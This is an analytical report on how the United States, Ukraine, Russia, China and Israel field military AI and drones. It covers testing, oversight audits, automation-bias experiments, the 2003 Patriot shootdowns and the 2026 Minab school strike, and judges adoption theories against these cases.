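Kane and Chaudhry are a little too harsh when they object that Trump put no office in charge of making sure the systems are reliable and set aside no money for it. He gave the defence secretary and the director of national intelligence 120 days to submit standard testing methods, but he did not say who would then test each system, and he made a proposed AI test range depend on future funding. The one-month deadline for new models, which Kane and Chaudhry attribute to this memorandum, comes from Hegseth's January strategy. Trump asked only for models to reach users "without delay".

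### The dispute with Anthropic

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over surveillance and autonomous weapons is about who sets the limits on military AI. Hegseth's strategy calls for models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". In his view, the law and the chain of command, not a supplier, should decide what the armed forces do.

There is a good case for requiring suppliers to allow "any lawful use" of their models. Voters can remove a president but not a software company's board, and no commander wants to lose a tool mid-battle over a contract dispute. But "lawful" leaves a great deal open. The Pentagon writes its own policy on autonomous weapons and can rewrite it, so the phrase may permit next year what the department forbids today. A supplier may also know better than the military where its model is unreliable.

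Trump's June memorandum supports Hegseth's side without naming Anthropic. It requires agencies to use contract clauses or other means to ensure no company can disable, degrade or secretly alter a system the armed forces depend on. Agencies must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy. An agency head can grant an exception of up to a year but must report it to the White House within 30 days.

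The Pentagon has also made it harder for AI companies to refuse its terms. On 1 May it raised the number of companies cleared to supply frontier models for its most classified networks from one to eight. OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed contracts without the limits that Anthropic had demanded, and both faced criticism and resignations from staff. In 2025, Google had lifted its ban on AI in weapons.

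A single company can therefore delay a deployment but probably not prevent one. More suppliers also mean more models to examine. Kane and Chaudhry find that the Pentagon has not added enough testing staff, facilities or lawyers to keep up.

### Drones and the Autonomous Warfare Command

American drone programmes have moved much more slowly than American software. In 2023 the Biden administration launched Replicator to supply thousands of cheap autonomous drones and other vehicles within two years. By its deadline in August 2025 it had delivered only hundreds. Most were Switchblades, which cost about $100,000 each, while most of Ukraine's expendable drones cost less than $1,000.

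On 30 September 2026 Hegseth announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command to bring the military's scattered drone efforts under one four-star headquarters. He called the team setting it up Project Agincourt, after the battle of 1415 in which English longbows beat a larger French army. France went on to win the Hundred Years' War, as Vincent (2026) notes in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*.

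Vincent obtained a memo of 30 November that contains the team's deadlines. The Pentagon is to send Trump its choice of commander by 7 January 2027, and the command is to reach its first working capability by 1 October 2027. A new command of this kind needs authorisation from Congress. If that doesn't come, the proposal in the memo is for the defence secretary to delegate the powers he already has.

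Hegseth also wants the Army, Navy and other services each to form a component of the command, according to *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* (Myers and Tucker, 2026). That would leave some specialists close to the units they support, and might avoid the resentment that some British battalions felt when the Machine Gun Corps took their guns. The memo also called for guidance by 4 December on career fields in robotics. Under Stephen Rosen's theory, this would be the most important part of the plan, because it could give drone specialists a path to promotion.

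Congress may add rules. In June, Senator Mark Kelly put a provision into the annual defence bill to keep people in charge of lethal force, according to O'Shaughnessy and Oyer's *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (2026). In July, the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reported that a Senate panel had approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons. Congress was still considering safeguards in late October, according to Price's *U.S. military forges ahead on autonomous weaponry* (2026). Writing rules is harder because nobody agrees on what "autonomous weapons" means, as Tan points out in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026).

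### Eight barriers to adoption

Steckler set out to explain why the American military finds this so hard, drawing on his own service and on interviews with people in the Pentagon, the defence industry, universities and the Ukrainian armed forces. He used autonomous drones as his main case and sorted the obstacles into eight kinds. The last column of the table summarises what he thinks would happen in an all-out war with a country such as China.

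| Barrier | Example | Would a major war remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| Technology | Image-recognition models run about 30 per cent worse on small onboard computers than in a laboratory | Partly |
| Culture | The Army kept pairing Apache helicopters with ageing Shadow drones until 2025 | Mostly, after a slow start |
| Bureaucracy | Replicator had one office buying the Switchblade's aircraft and another its munition | Mostly |
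| Politics | Congress has repeatedly stopped the Air Force from retiring its Global Hawk drones | Mostly, and early |
| Industry | American drone makers rely on China for batteries and rare earth minerals | No, not quickly |
| Testing | An unmanned helicopter that first flew in 2013 was not ready for operations until 2019 | Partly, though some minimum standard would remain |
| Integration | In 2024 a warship's captain put off an AI update because he was unsure about using it in combat | No |
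| Oversight | Pilots in Afghanistan could wait up to an hour for permission to fire | Partly |

The Apache and Shadow case is the most instructive because the Army made two opposite mistakes. In Iraq in 2006, an Army aviation brigade paired drones with helicopters and reported mission success rates of up to 95 per cent, compared with 80 per cent when each worked alone. The Army then treated drones mainly as an extra pair of eyes for helicopter pilots. From 2014 it put Shadows and Apaches in the same units, although the Shadow took a long time to launch and could not fly in weather that an Apache could handle.

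The Army had used a new machine in an old way, and it refused to stop even as units began leaving their Shadows at home when they went to war. It named Steckler's squadron its best aviation battalion of 2021, partly for keeping the pairing. It was still publishing papers praising the idea in 2024, months after announcing the end of the programme.

Steckler would remove some barriers by speeding up purchasing and letting units report failures anonymously, but he would strengthen testing. In May 2025 the Pentagon cut the staff of its main testing office by nearly 74 per cent and its budget by 80 per cent. Two former directors warned that troops could end up with "shiny new tools that fail when it matters most".

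A list of eight barriers can explain almost any delay, which makes it hard to prove wrong. It is still useful for comparing image analysis with drones, as Horowitz's theory suggests. The United States has adopted targeting software faster than swarms of cheap drones, as the theory predicts. But drones also need factories, batteries and radio frequencies, so pilots' resistance may not be the main cause.

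The LUCAS attack drone is an exception. SpektreWorks, a company that may have as few as fifteen employees, copied it from Iran's Shahed drone. The company won a $30 million contract in summer 2025, and the drone was flying in combat less than a year later. LUCAS does much the same job as a cheap missile, so the armed forces could use it without much reorganisation. Horowitz would expect such quick adoption, but one drone is weak evidence that he is right.

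### The October 2026 audit

The Pentagon has had a programme called Responsible AI since 2021 to make its AI safe and trustworthy. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, reviewed the programme in *Artificial Intelligence*, published on 14 October 2026. Pentagon officials told the auditors that the department had 378 uses for AI as of February. Many are probably mundane. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* mentions predicting when equipment will need maintenance, analysing intelligence, supporting planners and matching people's skills to jobs.

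*Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that the office leading the programme had filled only three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026, and that 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's 2022 plan were still incomplete in April. A council that was supposed to coordinate the work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. *Pentagon Responsible AI* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), a blog's account of the audit, says that officials from four parts of the department ran into problems during that gap that the council could have helped with.

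The figure of three out of ten covers only the central office, which writes guidance and provides tools. The services and agencies are responsible for applying the principles to their own systems, so the figure is not a count of everyone in the Pentagon who checks its AI. Part of the office's job is to speed up adoption by building trust, so filling its posts would not necessarily slow adoption.

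The better evidence of weak oversight comes from the services and agencies themselves. The auditors asked ten of them about one AI system each. For four systems, respondents said that no requirement matched the department's Responsible AI principles, and for three, they were unsure whether anyone would continuously monitor the output, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026). Ten systems out of 378 are too few to estimate how common such gaps are.

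The Pentagon accepted the auditors' two recommendations to give the council clear duties and address the staff shortage. Since then it has become harder to tell who is in charge. In November the department renamed its AI office the Super Intelligence Office, after Trump ordered the term "AI" replaced throughout the government. The office's website now names only its two most senior officials. When a reporter asked who was running the Maven Smart System, spokespeople would not confirm a name (Vincent 2026, *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*).

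### Ukraine and Russia

Ukraine uses about 9,000 drones a day, and nearly all of them need a human pilot. AI mostly helps with the last part of the flight. Once a pilot has picked a target, the drone keeps flying towards it even if jamming cuts the radio link. The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company, sells this kind of guidance module for $300. CSIS research cited by Steckler found that AI-assisted navigation raised the share of drones that reached their targets from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent, though their strikes were still not very precise.

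Full autonomy is much rarer. The chief executive of The Fourth Law said in January 2026 that claims about drone swarms were "overstated". Ukraine trained more than 50,000 drone pilots in 2025 and is still recruiting, which would make little sense if its drones could fly themselves. Some units counter jamming more simply, by connecting the drone to its pilot with a long fibre-optic cable.

Before the full-scale invasion in 2022, Ukraine took one to two years to test and approve an unmanned system. The process now takes as little as two weeks. Troops do much of the remaining testing in combat, and they can reject what they are given. "If something goes bad, we simply stop using it," one soldier told Steckler. This works because the drones are cheap and a failure usually does little harm. It would be a poor way to test software that recommends targets to a whole army, because a fault could go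 unnoticed for weeks.

Ukraine's senior commanders at first resisted small piloted attack drones because they looked too low-tech, but gave way when front-line units demanded them. Small firms, volunteer engineers and soldiers now work closely together, and a government programme called Brave1 moves civilian technology into combat within weeks.

Russia's best-known weapon with AI features is the Lancet, a drone that dives into its target and explodes. *Constraint Breeds Lethality* (Ruzic, 2026), published by the US Army War College, reports about 2,800 Lancet strikes up to mid-2024 and says each drone costs $30,000 to $35,000. Some Lancets contain Nvidia processors that Russia smuggled in despite sanctions. Operators report problems directly to the manufacturer, which responds within weeks, according to Ruzic.

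The Lancet is in use, but how often it hits its targets is less certain. Russia claims a hit rate of 77.7 per cent, and Ruzic repeats the figure without checking it independently. A military has good reason to publicise its hits and withhold its misses.

It is also unclear how much of a Lancet's targeting is automated. Ruzic writes that Russian software selects targets without meaningful human review, but in a January 2026 strike he describes, a separate reconnaissance drone found a Ukrainian anti-aircraft gun and sent back its coordinates. That sounds more like an ordinary strike with good guidance than one in which the weapon selected its own target.

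### China and Israel

Most public evidence about Chinese military AI comes from theoretical writing, official statements and exercises. These are a better guide to what China's leaders want than to what its units can do.

Ruzic draws on two articles that Wang Ronghui published in the *PLA Daily*, the Chinese military's newspaper, in May 2023 and September 2025. Wang describes "dissipative warfare", in which one side creates disorder in the other's forces, politics and economy faster than the other can restore order. Ruzic interprets this as a plan to exploit the time Western officers spend reviewing an AI system's recommendations. His reading is plausible, but a theorist's ideas become doctrine only when officers teach them and troops practise them.

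Ruzic also reports that a group of unmanned boats patrolled and intercepted other vessels together in an exercise off Zhuhai in March 2026. This is evidence of a working demonstration, but it doesn't show how many units have such boats or how well they would work against an enemy jamming them. An older analysis by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found that neither China nor the United States had reorganised its forces around AI. China may have done so since, but its exercises and newspaper articles don't show that it has.

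China's advantage in manufacturing is easier to confirm. Its companies make more than 80 per cent of the world's commercial drones, and both Ukraine and Russia depend on Chinese parts. In a war that used up drones as fast as the one in Ukraine, China could replace its losses far more easily than the United States could.

Nobody outside China's leadership knows who could stop a military AI deployment there. Ruzic argues that an authoritarian government avoids the reviews that slow Western purchases. But a ruling party that insists on controlling its army might be wary of weapons that act on their own.

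The main public evidence about Israel's use of military AI is journalism that relies on unnamed officers. In 2024 the magazine +972 reported that the Israeli army had used a program called Lavender in Gaza to mark tens of thousands of men as suspected militants. The army replied that its software only helped analysts to cross-check information and did not identify militants. The magazine and the army therefore agree that Israel has fielded some kind of decision-support system, but disagree about how much its officers relied on it. The reports are also more than two years old, so they are weak evidence of how Israel uses AI in 2026.

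### Does scarcity make a military faster?

Ruzic argues that Western armed forces take five to ten years to field a system because they follow rules designed to avoid failure. In his account, Russia is short of money and parts, so it fields cheap weapons early and improves them in combat, while China combines Western technology with Russian speed. He treats Ukraine separately because no country could copy its methods in peacetime. He concludes that constraints have forced Russia into better choices, and that the United States could lose a future war by adapting too slowly.

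Ruzic calculates that a $30 million American Reaper drone that destroys 100 targets costs $300,000 per target, while a $30,000 loitering munition (an attack drone like Russia's Lancet) that destroys one target costs only $30,000. This assumes that the loitering munition never misses. At Russia's claimed hit rate, its cost rises to about $39,000 per target, and at a hit rate of 10 per cent it equals the Reaper's. The calculation also leaves out the drones that find targets for the Lancet, the missiles that the Reaper fires and the Reaper's value for reconnaissance.

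His account of the West is already partly out of date. The January strategy gave the Pentagon 30 days to field a new AI model, and LUCAS went from contract to combat in under a year. He also recommends Replicator as an example of rapid purchasing, although it delivered only a fraction of the drones planned.

The Chinese model has the weakest evidence of the three. Ruzic acknowledges that he inferred it from outside indicators because the institutions are closed to Western observers. He uses it to argue that a rich country can be as quick as a desperate one, which may be true, but this evidence isn't enough to establish it.

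His useful point is that armed forces should measure both how well a weapon performs in a trial and how quickly they correct its faults. Ukraine is much better evidence for this than Russia or China. But Ukraine corrected faults quickly because an invasion threatened its existence and because it was willing to let soldiers discover them.

The table summarises practice in the five countries as of December 2026. "Weak" marks entries that rest on claims by one side, unnamed sources or inference by outside observers.

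| | In use | Speed of fielding | Change in doctrine | Testing | Who can stop a deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **United States** | Maven with language models, and office chatbots | Fast for software, slow for drones | Little so far, with a drone command planned | Required by law for weapons, but the main testing office lost most of its staff | Pentagon leaders, Congress and sometimes a unit's commander |
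| **Ukraine** | AI guidance on piloted drones | Very fast, with approval in as little as two weeks | Large, with drones now central to the fighting | Brief, then in combat | Senior commanders, and in practice the units themselves |
| **Russia** | Lancets and reconnaissance drones with image recognition | Fast, with upgrades in weeks (weak) | Units pass on lessons from combat (weak) | Mostly in combat (weak) | Unclear |
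| **China** | Unmanned boats in an exercise (weak) | Unclear, though its drone industry is very large | Much theory, but little evidence of new practice (weak) | Unclear | Presumably the party leadership (weak) |
| **Israel** | Decision support for targeting in Gaza (weak on details) | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Officers who approve targets (weak) |

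## Can these theories tell which states will field AI safely?

The theories of Horowitz, Rosen and Posen predict which militaries will adopt a new weapon, and roughly how fast. None of the three set out to predict safety, and speed is a poor proxy for it, because a state can be careful or careless whether it adopts a weapon quickly or slowly. The theories suggest which pressures lead a military to skip precautions, but experiments and past accidents are a better guide to what makes automated weapons safe to use.

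### Four things an outsider could check

Reckless fielding means putting a system into use before anyone understands how it fails, or before its users can catch the failures. Counting accidents is a poor way to detect it, because a careless force can be lucky for years. An outsider could look for four practices instead:

- **Testing before use.** People independent of the project try the system on the task it will do, in conditions like those of war.
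- **Trained users.** The people who act on its output know where it tends to go wrong and have practised overruling it.
- **Power to halt.** A named person can switch it off quickly, without asking the supplier or a minister.
- **Reporting of failures.** Users can report errors without fear, and someone outside the unit investigates them.

Governments already accept much of this on paper. *Military Implications in the Age of AI* (2025) lists reliability, well-defined uses and the ability to deactivate a system among the responsibilities of using military AI. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports that by October 2024 nearly 60 countries had endorsed a declaration urging states to train users to understand a system's limits. Endorsing a declaration takes little effort, so it is weak evidence of what a country's soldiers do.

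Testers also have to keep repeating their tests. Kane and Chaudhry point out that the Pentagon's older AI did one task and stayed the same, whereas a general language model does many tasks and changes constantly. Passing results for one version are weak evidence about a version released a month later. CNAS (2025) also calls for testing that keeps pace with the technology.

Failure reporting is the hardest of the four to check, and it distorts comparisons between countries because a state that hides its errors will look safer than one that investigates them.

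### What the theories imply

Horowitz's adoption capacity could make a state's use of AI safer or less safe. A rich state with a flexible military can pay for test ranges and realistic exercises, and take time to retrain its people. It can also spend the same money on fielding more systems sooner. His theory helps to show how much a state could do for safety, but not whether its leaders will want to do it.

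Kuo's theory makes a clearer prediction. An overstretched military funds its gamble on a new capability by cutting elsewhere, and testers, lawyers and the staff who track civilian harm are easy to cut because they do not fight. The warning sign would be a state taking on new commitments it cannot fund while cutting its safety staff and increasing its AI budget.

Rosen's point about promotion also applies to testers. An officer who spends ten years finding faults in AI should have a fair chance of becoming a general. If testers are not promoted past major while officers who field systems quickly are, testing will weaken, whatever the official policy is.

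Posen expects ministers to intervene when a foreign threat grows, but they might demand either more care or more speed. Ministers who fear losing a race may treat every test as a delay. Inkstick's *The Pentagon’s AI Surge Is a Reckless, Unviable Defense Strategy* criticizes Hegseth's January strategy on these grounds, arguing that it measures success by how fast the department deploys AI rather than how well the AI works.

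### Lindsay's argument about institutions

Jon Lindsay's *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* takes a different approach, considering which tasks suit AI. It starts from an economic account in which a decision needs data, a prediction, a judgement about what matters, and an action. Software can predict the chance of rain, but whether someone should carry an umbrella also depends on how much they mind getting wet. As AI makes prediction easier, good data and clear judgement become more valuable.

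Companies often do the same task millions of times, keep standard records, operate under stable laws and agree on what counts as success. But wars are rare, the enemy changes its behaviour on purpose, and people on the same side disagree about what they are fighting for. Lindsay therefore expects automation to work best where a task already has settled rules, standard records and agreed aims. In a military, that mostly means logistics, personnel, medicine and some intelligence work.

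Lindsay revives a warning that the computer scientist David Parnas gave in 1985, when he resigned from a panel advising on the software for President Reagan's missile shield. He argued that nobody could test the software under realistic conditions before a war. Programmers normally fix military software in the field (in Vietnam they left debugging notes on the walls of the trucks that carried the computers), but they would not have time to do so in a nuclear war lasting 30 to 90 minutes.

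Lindsay also expects AI to do harm when it works. Every system needs people to supply data, repair faults and settle disputes between the offices that share it, so adopting AI may make a military more complicated and more dependent on skilled staff. Enemies will try to corrupt the data or move the fighting somewhere the data doesn't cover. And a state that fights with machines gives its enemy no idea how many casualties it would accept. The enemy might find out by attacking civilians or dragging out the war, so sparing soldiers could lead to more civilian deaths. Lindsay presents this argument about casualties as speculation, though he cites some evidence from American drone campaigns in Pakistan.

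Part of Lindsay's argument is out of date. In 2023, he could still call artificial general intelligence science fiction and list long chains of reasoning among the things AI did badly. The leading models of 2026 are much better at reasoning, but they still depend on the records people give them and cannot determine what a war is for.

Bombing fixed sites is one of the most bureaucratic parts of war, so the targeting of Iran in 2026 isn't a counterexample, even though it was combat on a huge scale. Software could speed up the work so much because analysts keep a file on each site and follow a standard procedure for approving it. Institutionalised work like this is easy to automate even when the information in the files is wrong.

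### Do dictators prefer machines?

Rulers who fear their own officers have a reason to want autonomous weapons. A drone can't join a coup or refuse to fire on a crowd, and a ruler with enough drones needs fewer soldiers. This argument implies that the least secure rulers will give their weapons the most autonomy.

The opposing argument is that such rulers would then have to trust whoever programs and operates the machines. A plotter in an ordinary army must win over many officers, but a few engineers or a foreign hacker could turn a whole fleet of drones against the ruler at once. On this view, an insecure ruler would keep weapons under tight central control and use AI mainly to watch people, including the officers.

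Lindsay's reasoning supports the part about surveillance. A police state has the conditions AI needs, including plenty of data on its citizens, few privacy laws and broad agreement at the top that the regime must survive. Lindsay expects AI to make such states better at repression, and adds that democracies with authoritarian tendencies will also be drawn to this use. But this argument concerns domestic control, and a state that is good at tracking dissidents may still be bad at finding tanks. There is too little evidence on weapons to choose between the two arguments.

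Neither theory is directly about safety. Caitlin Talmadge's research on how rulers who fear coups limit training and initiative is more relevant. Tight control might give such a ruler strong power to halt an AI system. But poorly trained users would miss the system's errors, and officers who feared punishment would not report them.

Democracies have auditors, courts and a free press, but these usually discover failures only after they happen. An elected government can also waive its own tests. Regime type therefore seems a better guide to whether outsiders will hear about an accident than to whether one will happen.

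### How people respond to a machine's advice

Most militaries promise that a person will check what the software recommends. The check does little good if that person has automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should raise doubt. The opposite error is algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's advice that should be followed.

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested both on a thousand adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants judged whether pictured aircraft were friendly or hostile, using features such as the shape of the tail. They did five practice rounds with feedback, then ten real ones with a limit of ten or seven seconds and parts of the aircraft hidden. In most rounds they then received advice and could change their answer. Horowitz and Kahn randomly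 varied whether the advice came from an AI or a human analyst, whether it was right, and whether the accompanying note said the adviser had been extensively tested or was still being tested.

People with moderate knowledge and experience of AI were the most likely to change an answer after AI advice. On an index of knowledge, familiarity and experience, the estimated chance of doing so was 20 per cent at the bottom, 25 per cent in the middle and 16 per cent at the top. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which beginners overrate what they know. If they are right, a military that gives all its staff an AI account and a short course could move them from trusting AI too little to trusting it too much.

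These percentages count every change of answer, though, including changes from wrong to right, so they measure how much people relied on the AI better than they measure mistakes. The top of the curve is also based on few people, since only 25 of the 9,000 answered both quiz questions about AI correctly.

In a follow-up experiment in May 2025, 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, did the same task. Kahn and colleagues compared them with 702 young people from the earlier survey who had been to university. The comparison used only the easier rounds, in which a careful person could see the right answer.

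| | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Average score in practice rounds | 52% | 77% |
| Switched to a wrong answer on AI advice, share of all trials | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| The same, when the advice was wrong (estimated) | 18.2% | 8.3% |
| Did not take correct AI advice, share of all trials | 45.1% | 44.4% |

The cadets were about half as likely as the public to follow bad advice. They also changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser had been extensively tested (8.5 per cent, against 4.6 per cent), while testing made little difference to how often the public changed theirs. This is encouraging, but it means well-trained users depend on honest information about testing and will trust the wrong systems if a military skips the tests or exaggerates the results.

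It is less clear why the cadets did better. The public scored close to chance in practice, and people who are guessing have good reason to take advice. But the cadets' advantage remained after Kahn and colleagues controlled for practice scores and AI background, neither of which had a significant effect. Military training may be the reason, but the experiment could not show this.

The last row of the table probably overstates how much more likely people are to reject good advice than to accept bad advice, because it appears to include trials in which the AI agreed with the cadet's first answer. A cadet who rightly kept that answer would count as having rejected good advice. The comparison covers 516 trials, which is close to the total number that should have had AI advice, about 519 (236 cadets × five easy rounds × 44 per cent).

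The cadets were not experienced officers, and no lives depended on their answers. The experiment also did not test errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the machine raised no alarm. Kahn and colleagues cite earlier research that found people make more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate machine than with one whose accuracy varies. A good record in testing could therefore make users less alert to the failures that remain.

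### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, the US Army's Patriot missile system shot down two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18, killing three aircrew. Patriot contained no modern AI, but its crews had the same job as many people who supervise AI today.

In semi-automatic mode, Patriot needs an operator to authorise each shot, but in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, a system built to stop nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where almost anything on the radar would be hostile. But Patriot worked at lower altitudes, in crowded skies. When the Army fielded it in 1984, it advised against using the automatic mode.

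That changed after the 1991 Gulf War, in which crews used automatic mode against Iraqi Scud missiles, which moved too fast for a person to manage each shot. The Army was pleased with the results. Hawley, a psychologist who had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s, wrote a paper in 1992 warning that people supervise automated systems badly. He failed to persuade the Army, which went on to reduce its crews' training and experience.

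Over 30 days in 2003, Patriot crews faced nine enemy ballistic missiles and some 41,000 flights by friendly aircraft. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, concluded that Patriot's largely automatic operating method suited heavy missile attacks but was a poor match for these conditions. A system that mistook a friendly flight for a missile only once in 10,000 times would raise about four false alarms over 41,000 flights, nearly half the number of real attacks. A system can therefore classify almost every flight correctly and still be wrong in a large share of the cases where it identifies a target. The two shootdowns of friendly aircraft made up 18 per cent of Patriot's engagements, according to the U.S. Army Research Laboratory.

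Several safeguards failed at once. The electronic system for identifying friendly aircraft performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises. The battery that shot down the Tornado also lacked the codes to read a simpler signal that all coalition aircraft used. An RAF inquiry, reported by Energy Daily, found that Patriot used generic criteria not adapted to conditions in Iraq and mistook the Tornado for a radar-homing missile. Patriot officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for twelve years, so some of their skills for tracking aircraft had "atrophied", according to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003).

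After the first shootdown, commanders had crews keep their launchers on standby so that nothing could fire until a person had taken a second look. Then radar interference produced a false missile track, and an officer at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." The officer meant only to prepare, but the batteries were still in automatic mode, so a launcher fired as soon as it was ready. With no missile to hit, the interceptor hit the F-18.

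Hawley concluded that an automated system with a badly trained crew is in effect fully automated. The Army later taught crews to question the system's identifications, but by 2017 it had not made the training much longer. The episode also fits Rosen's theory, because Hawley had the right answer eleven years early but had no power over anyone's training or career.

### Targeting errors since 2023

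On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit an elementary school and its grounds in the southern town of Minab. Reported death tolls range from 150 to 175. A UN mission counted 157, and Bloomberg reported that at least 123 of the dead were children.

*How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026) explains that the site had changed but the American intelligence file on it was out of date. Bloomberg spoke to officials involved in an unpublished Pentagon review. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarises their findings: old satellite images, staff cuts, and too much reliance on AI for work that used to take analysts hours. The office responsible for protecting civilians was among those that had lost staff.

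Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the school site as a target, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). If Bloomberg's sources are right, AI played some part in the error, but how large a part is still unknown. The Pentagon had not published its findings by late October, and David Petraeus, a retired general, could say only that he believed a person had made the final decision. The evidence in Erfan's article does not fully support its headline. An analyst working by hand from the same outdated file could have made the same mistake, though a slower process would have left more time to notice the school.

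The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026) reports that Central Command has since tightened its procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence. Using AI this way may be sensible, because software can quickly do the tedious work of comparing an old file with a new photograph, but the new software needs testing too.

The evidence from Gaza is even less settled. Early reports about Lavender, the program that marked men as suspected militants, said officers had only seconds to approve each name. Kahn and colleagues think that claim was probably wrong. They think the results reflected how much uncertainty Israeli commanders had decided to accept. If so, more attentive reviewers would not have solved the problem, because they would still have applied the commanders' rule.

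### An illustration of review time

Faster software can leave people less time to review each target. Suppose a hypothetical headquarters has 20 reviewers who each work a 12-hour shift and do nothing but check targets, with one person checking each target. Together they have 14,400 minutes a day.

| Targets a day | Minutes per target |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 14.4 |
| 5,000 | 2.9 |

The two daily totals were reported for the war with Iran. The figure of 20 people comes from the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, which used Maven to match the performance of a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 people in 2003. At the higher rate, it would take 100 reviewers to keep spending 14.4 minutes on each target.

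An average can mislead because some targets need more attention than others. If the reviewers spent 20 minutes on each of the 500 hardest cases, they would have about one minute for each of the other 4,500. That might be enough for an isolated radar station, if somebody had sorted the cases correctly. But a school listed as a military building would probably be sorted with the easy cases.

Commanders could also have reviewers check only the targets they meant to strike. American forces hit about 340 targets a day in Iran, which would allow 42 minutes for each. The time would not help a reviewer who had only the old file.

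### The predictions against current practice

The table compares what each theory implies about safety with what the five countries were doing in 2026. Most of the evidence is American.

| Theory | Implication for safety | Current practice | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Horowitz:** money and organisation | Capable states can afford good testing, or can field more AI sooner | The United States has ample means but cut its main testing office | No clear prediction |
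| **Kuo:** commitments outrun means | Overstretched states sacrifice safeguards | The United States cut safeguards. Ukraine tests briefly because it is fighting for survival | Partly fits |
| **Rosen:** promotion | Testing lasts only if testers can rise | The Pentagon plans careers in robotics, while its Responsible AI office is short of staff | Fits so far, but it is early |
| **Posen:** threat and civilian pressure | Ministers intervene, for speed or for care | Hegseth demands speed, and some senators want limits | No clear prediction |
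| **Talmadge:** fear of coups | Insecure rulers have badly trained users and hidden failures | Russian drone crews reportedly pass faults to the manufacturer, which responds within weeks | Doubtful, on weak evidence |
| **Lindsay:** institutions | AI is safer in routine, well-recorded work | Routine targeting grew very fast, and an outdated file led to Minab | Partly fits |

Kuo's theory comes closest to giving a useful warning, but it may be right about the United States for the wrong reason. The US government could afford to keep its testers but chose to have fewer, which seems to reflect a belief about what wins wars more than a shortage of money. Kuo was also writing about peacetime, so Ukraine is not a fair test of his theory.

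Ukraine is a difficult case for several of the theories. Its two-week approvals seem to leave recklessly little time for testing before use. But it does well on the power to halt and the reporting of failures, because its soldiers can reject a weapon and work closely with the people who make it. No theory in the table predicts that combination, and a single overall safety score would hide it.

A military's own history may be a better guide to how safely it will field AI than any of these theories. The US Army ignored warnings about Patriot for eleven years and changed its procedures only after three deaths. Central Command tightened its targeting after Minab. Both cases suggest that forces improve after a failure too public to ignore, so they may not fix AI systems whose failures stay hidden.

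### The cost of waiting

Safeguards take time, and people can die because a useful system arrives late. Kreps (2025), in *AI on the Frontline*, notes that laser-guided bombs were technically ready in Vietnam well before American forces used them widely. Until then, crews had to use less accurate bombs. The resulting deaths are impossible to count, so they get less attention than an accident with a new weapon.

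Distrusting a machine can also get people killed. In 1988 the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, overruled it.

The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, has published arguments on this side. *Is the Pentagon Slowing Artificial Intelligence Adoption?* warns that new layers of bureaucracy could keep useful tools from the troops. *DoD's AI Balancing Act* (2025) warns that extreme scepticism could give the advantage to less scrupulous rivals, but it also recommends that the Pentagon build its own expertise in evaluating AI, introduce systems in phases and train senior officials to see through sales talk.

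The case for fielding a new system quickly is strongest when a country is already under attack and the system replaces something worse. It is much weaker for software that speeds up a bombing campaign when the military could wait a day for a new photograph of each target.

Speed and safety also conflict less than the argument suggests. Eoyang, a former defence official, argues in *Military AI needs guardrails* (2025) that protections keep adoption on track, and Patriot's record supports this. In 2003 its crews engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, and none caused damage or deaths. After the second shootdown, the US Air Force, which controlled Patriot operations, took away the crews' authority to fire on their own, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for a crew to ask permission, so the order in effect took Patriot out of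 the war, though by luck Iraq fired no more missiles that Patriot needed to stop.

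## What do past delays suggest about the risk of escalation?

When a military misjudges a weapon, its own soldiers usually die as a result, as Austria's did in 1866. The mistake can also help start or widen a war. Scholars use the term "inadvertent escalation" for a conflict that grows wider or more violent without any leader choosing that result.

Misjudging a weapon could lead to escalation in four ways. Rivals may disagree about who would win a war. Leaders may expect a quick victory. A state may attack because it fears losing a temporary lead, or fast systems may act before leaders can stop them. Each of these needs its own evidence and remedy. Careful testing might keep a machine from firing by mistake, but it would not reassure a government that expects to lose its lead in two years.

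### When rivals disagree about who would win

Both sides lose lives and money in a war, so they would do better to agree beforehand on roughly the terms that fighting would produce. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why they so often fail to do so.

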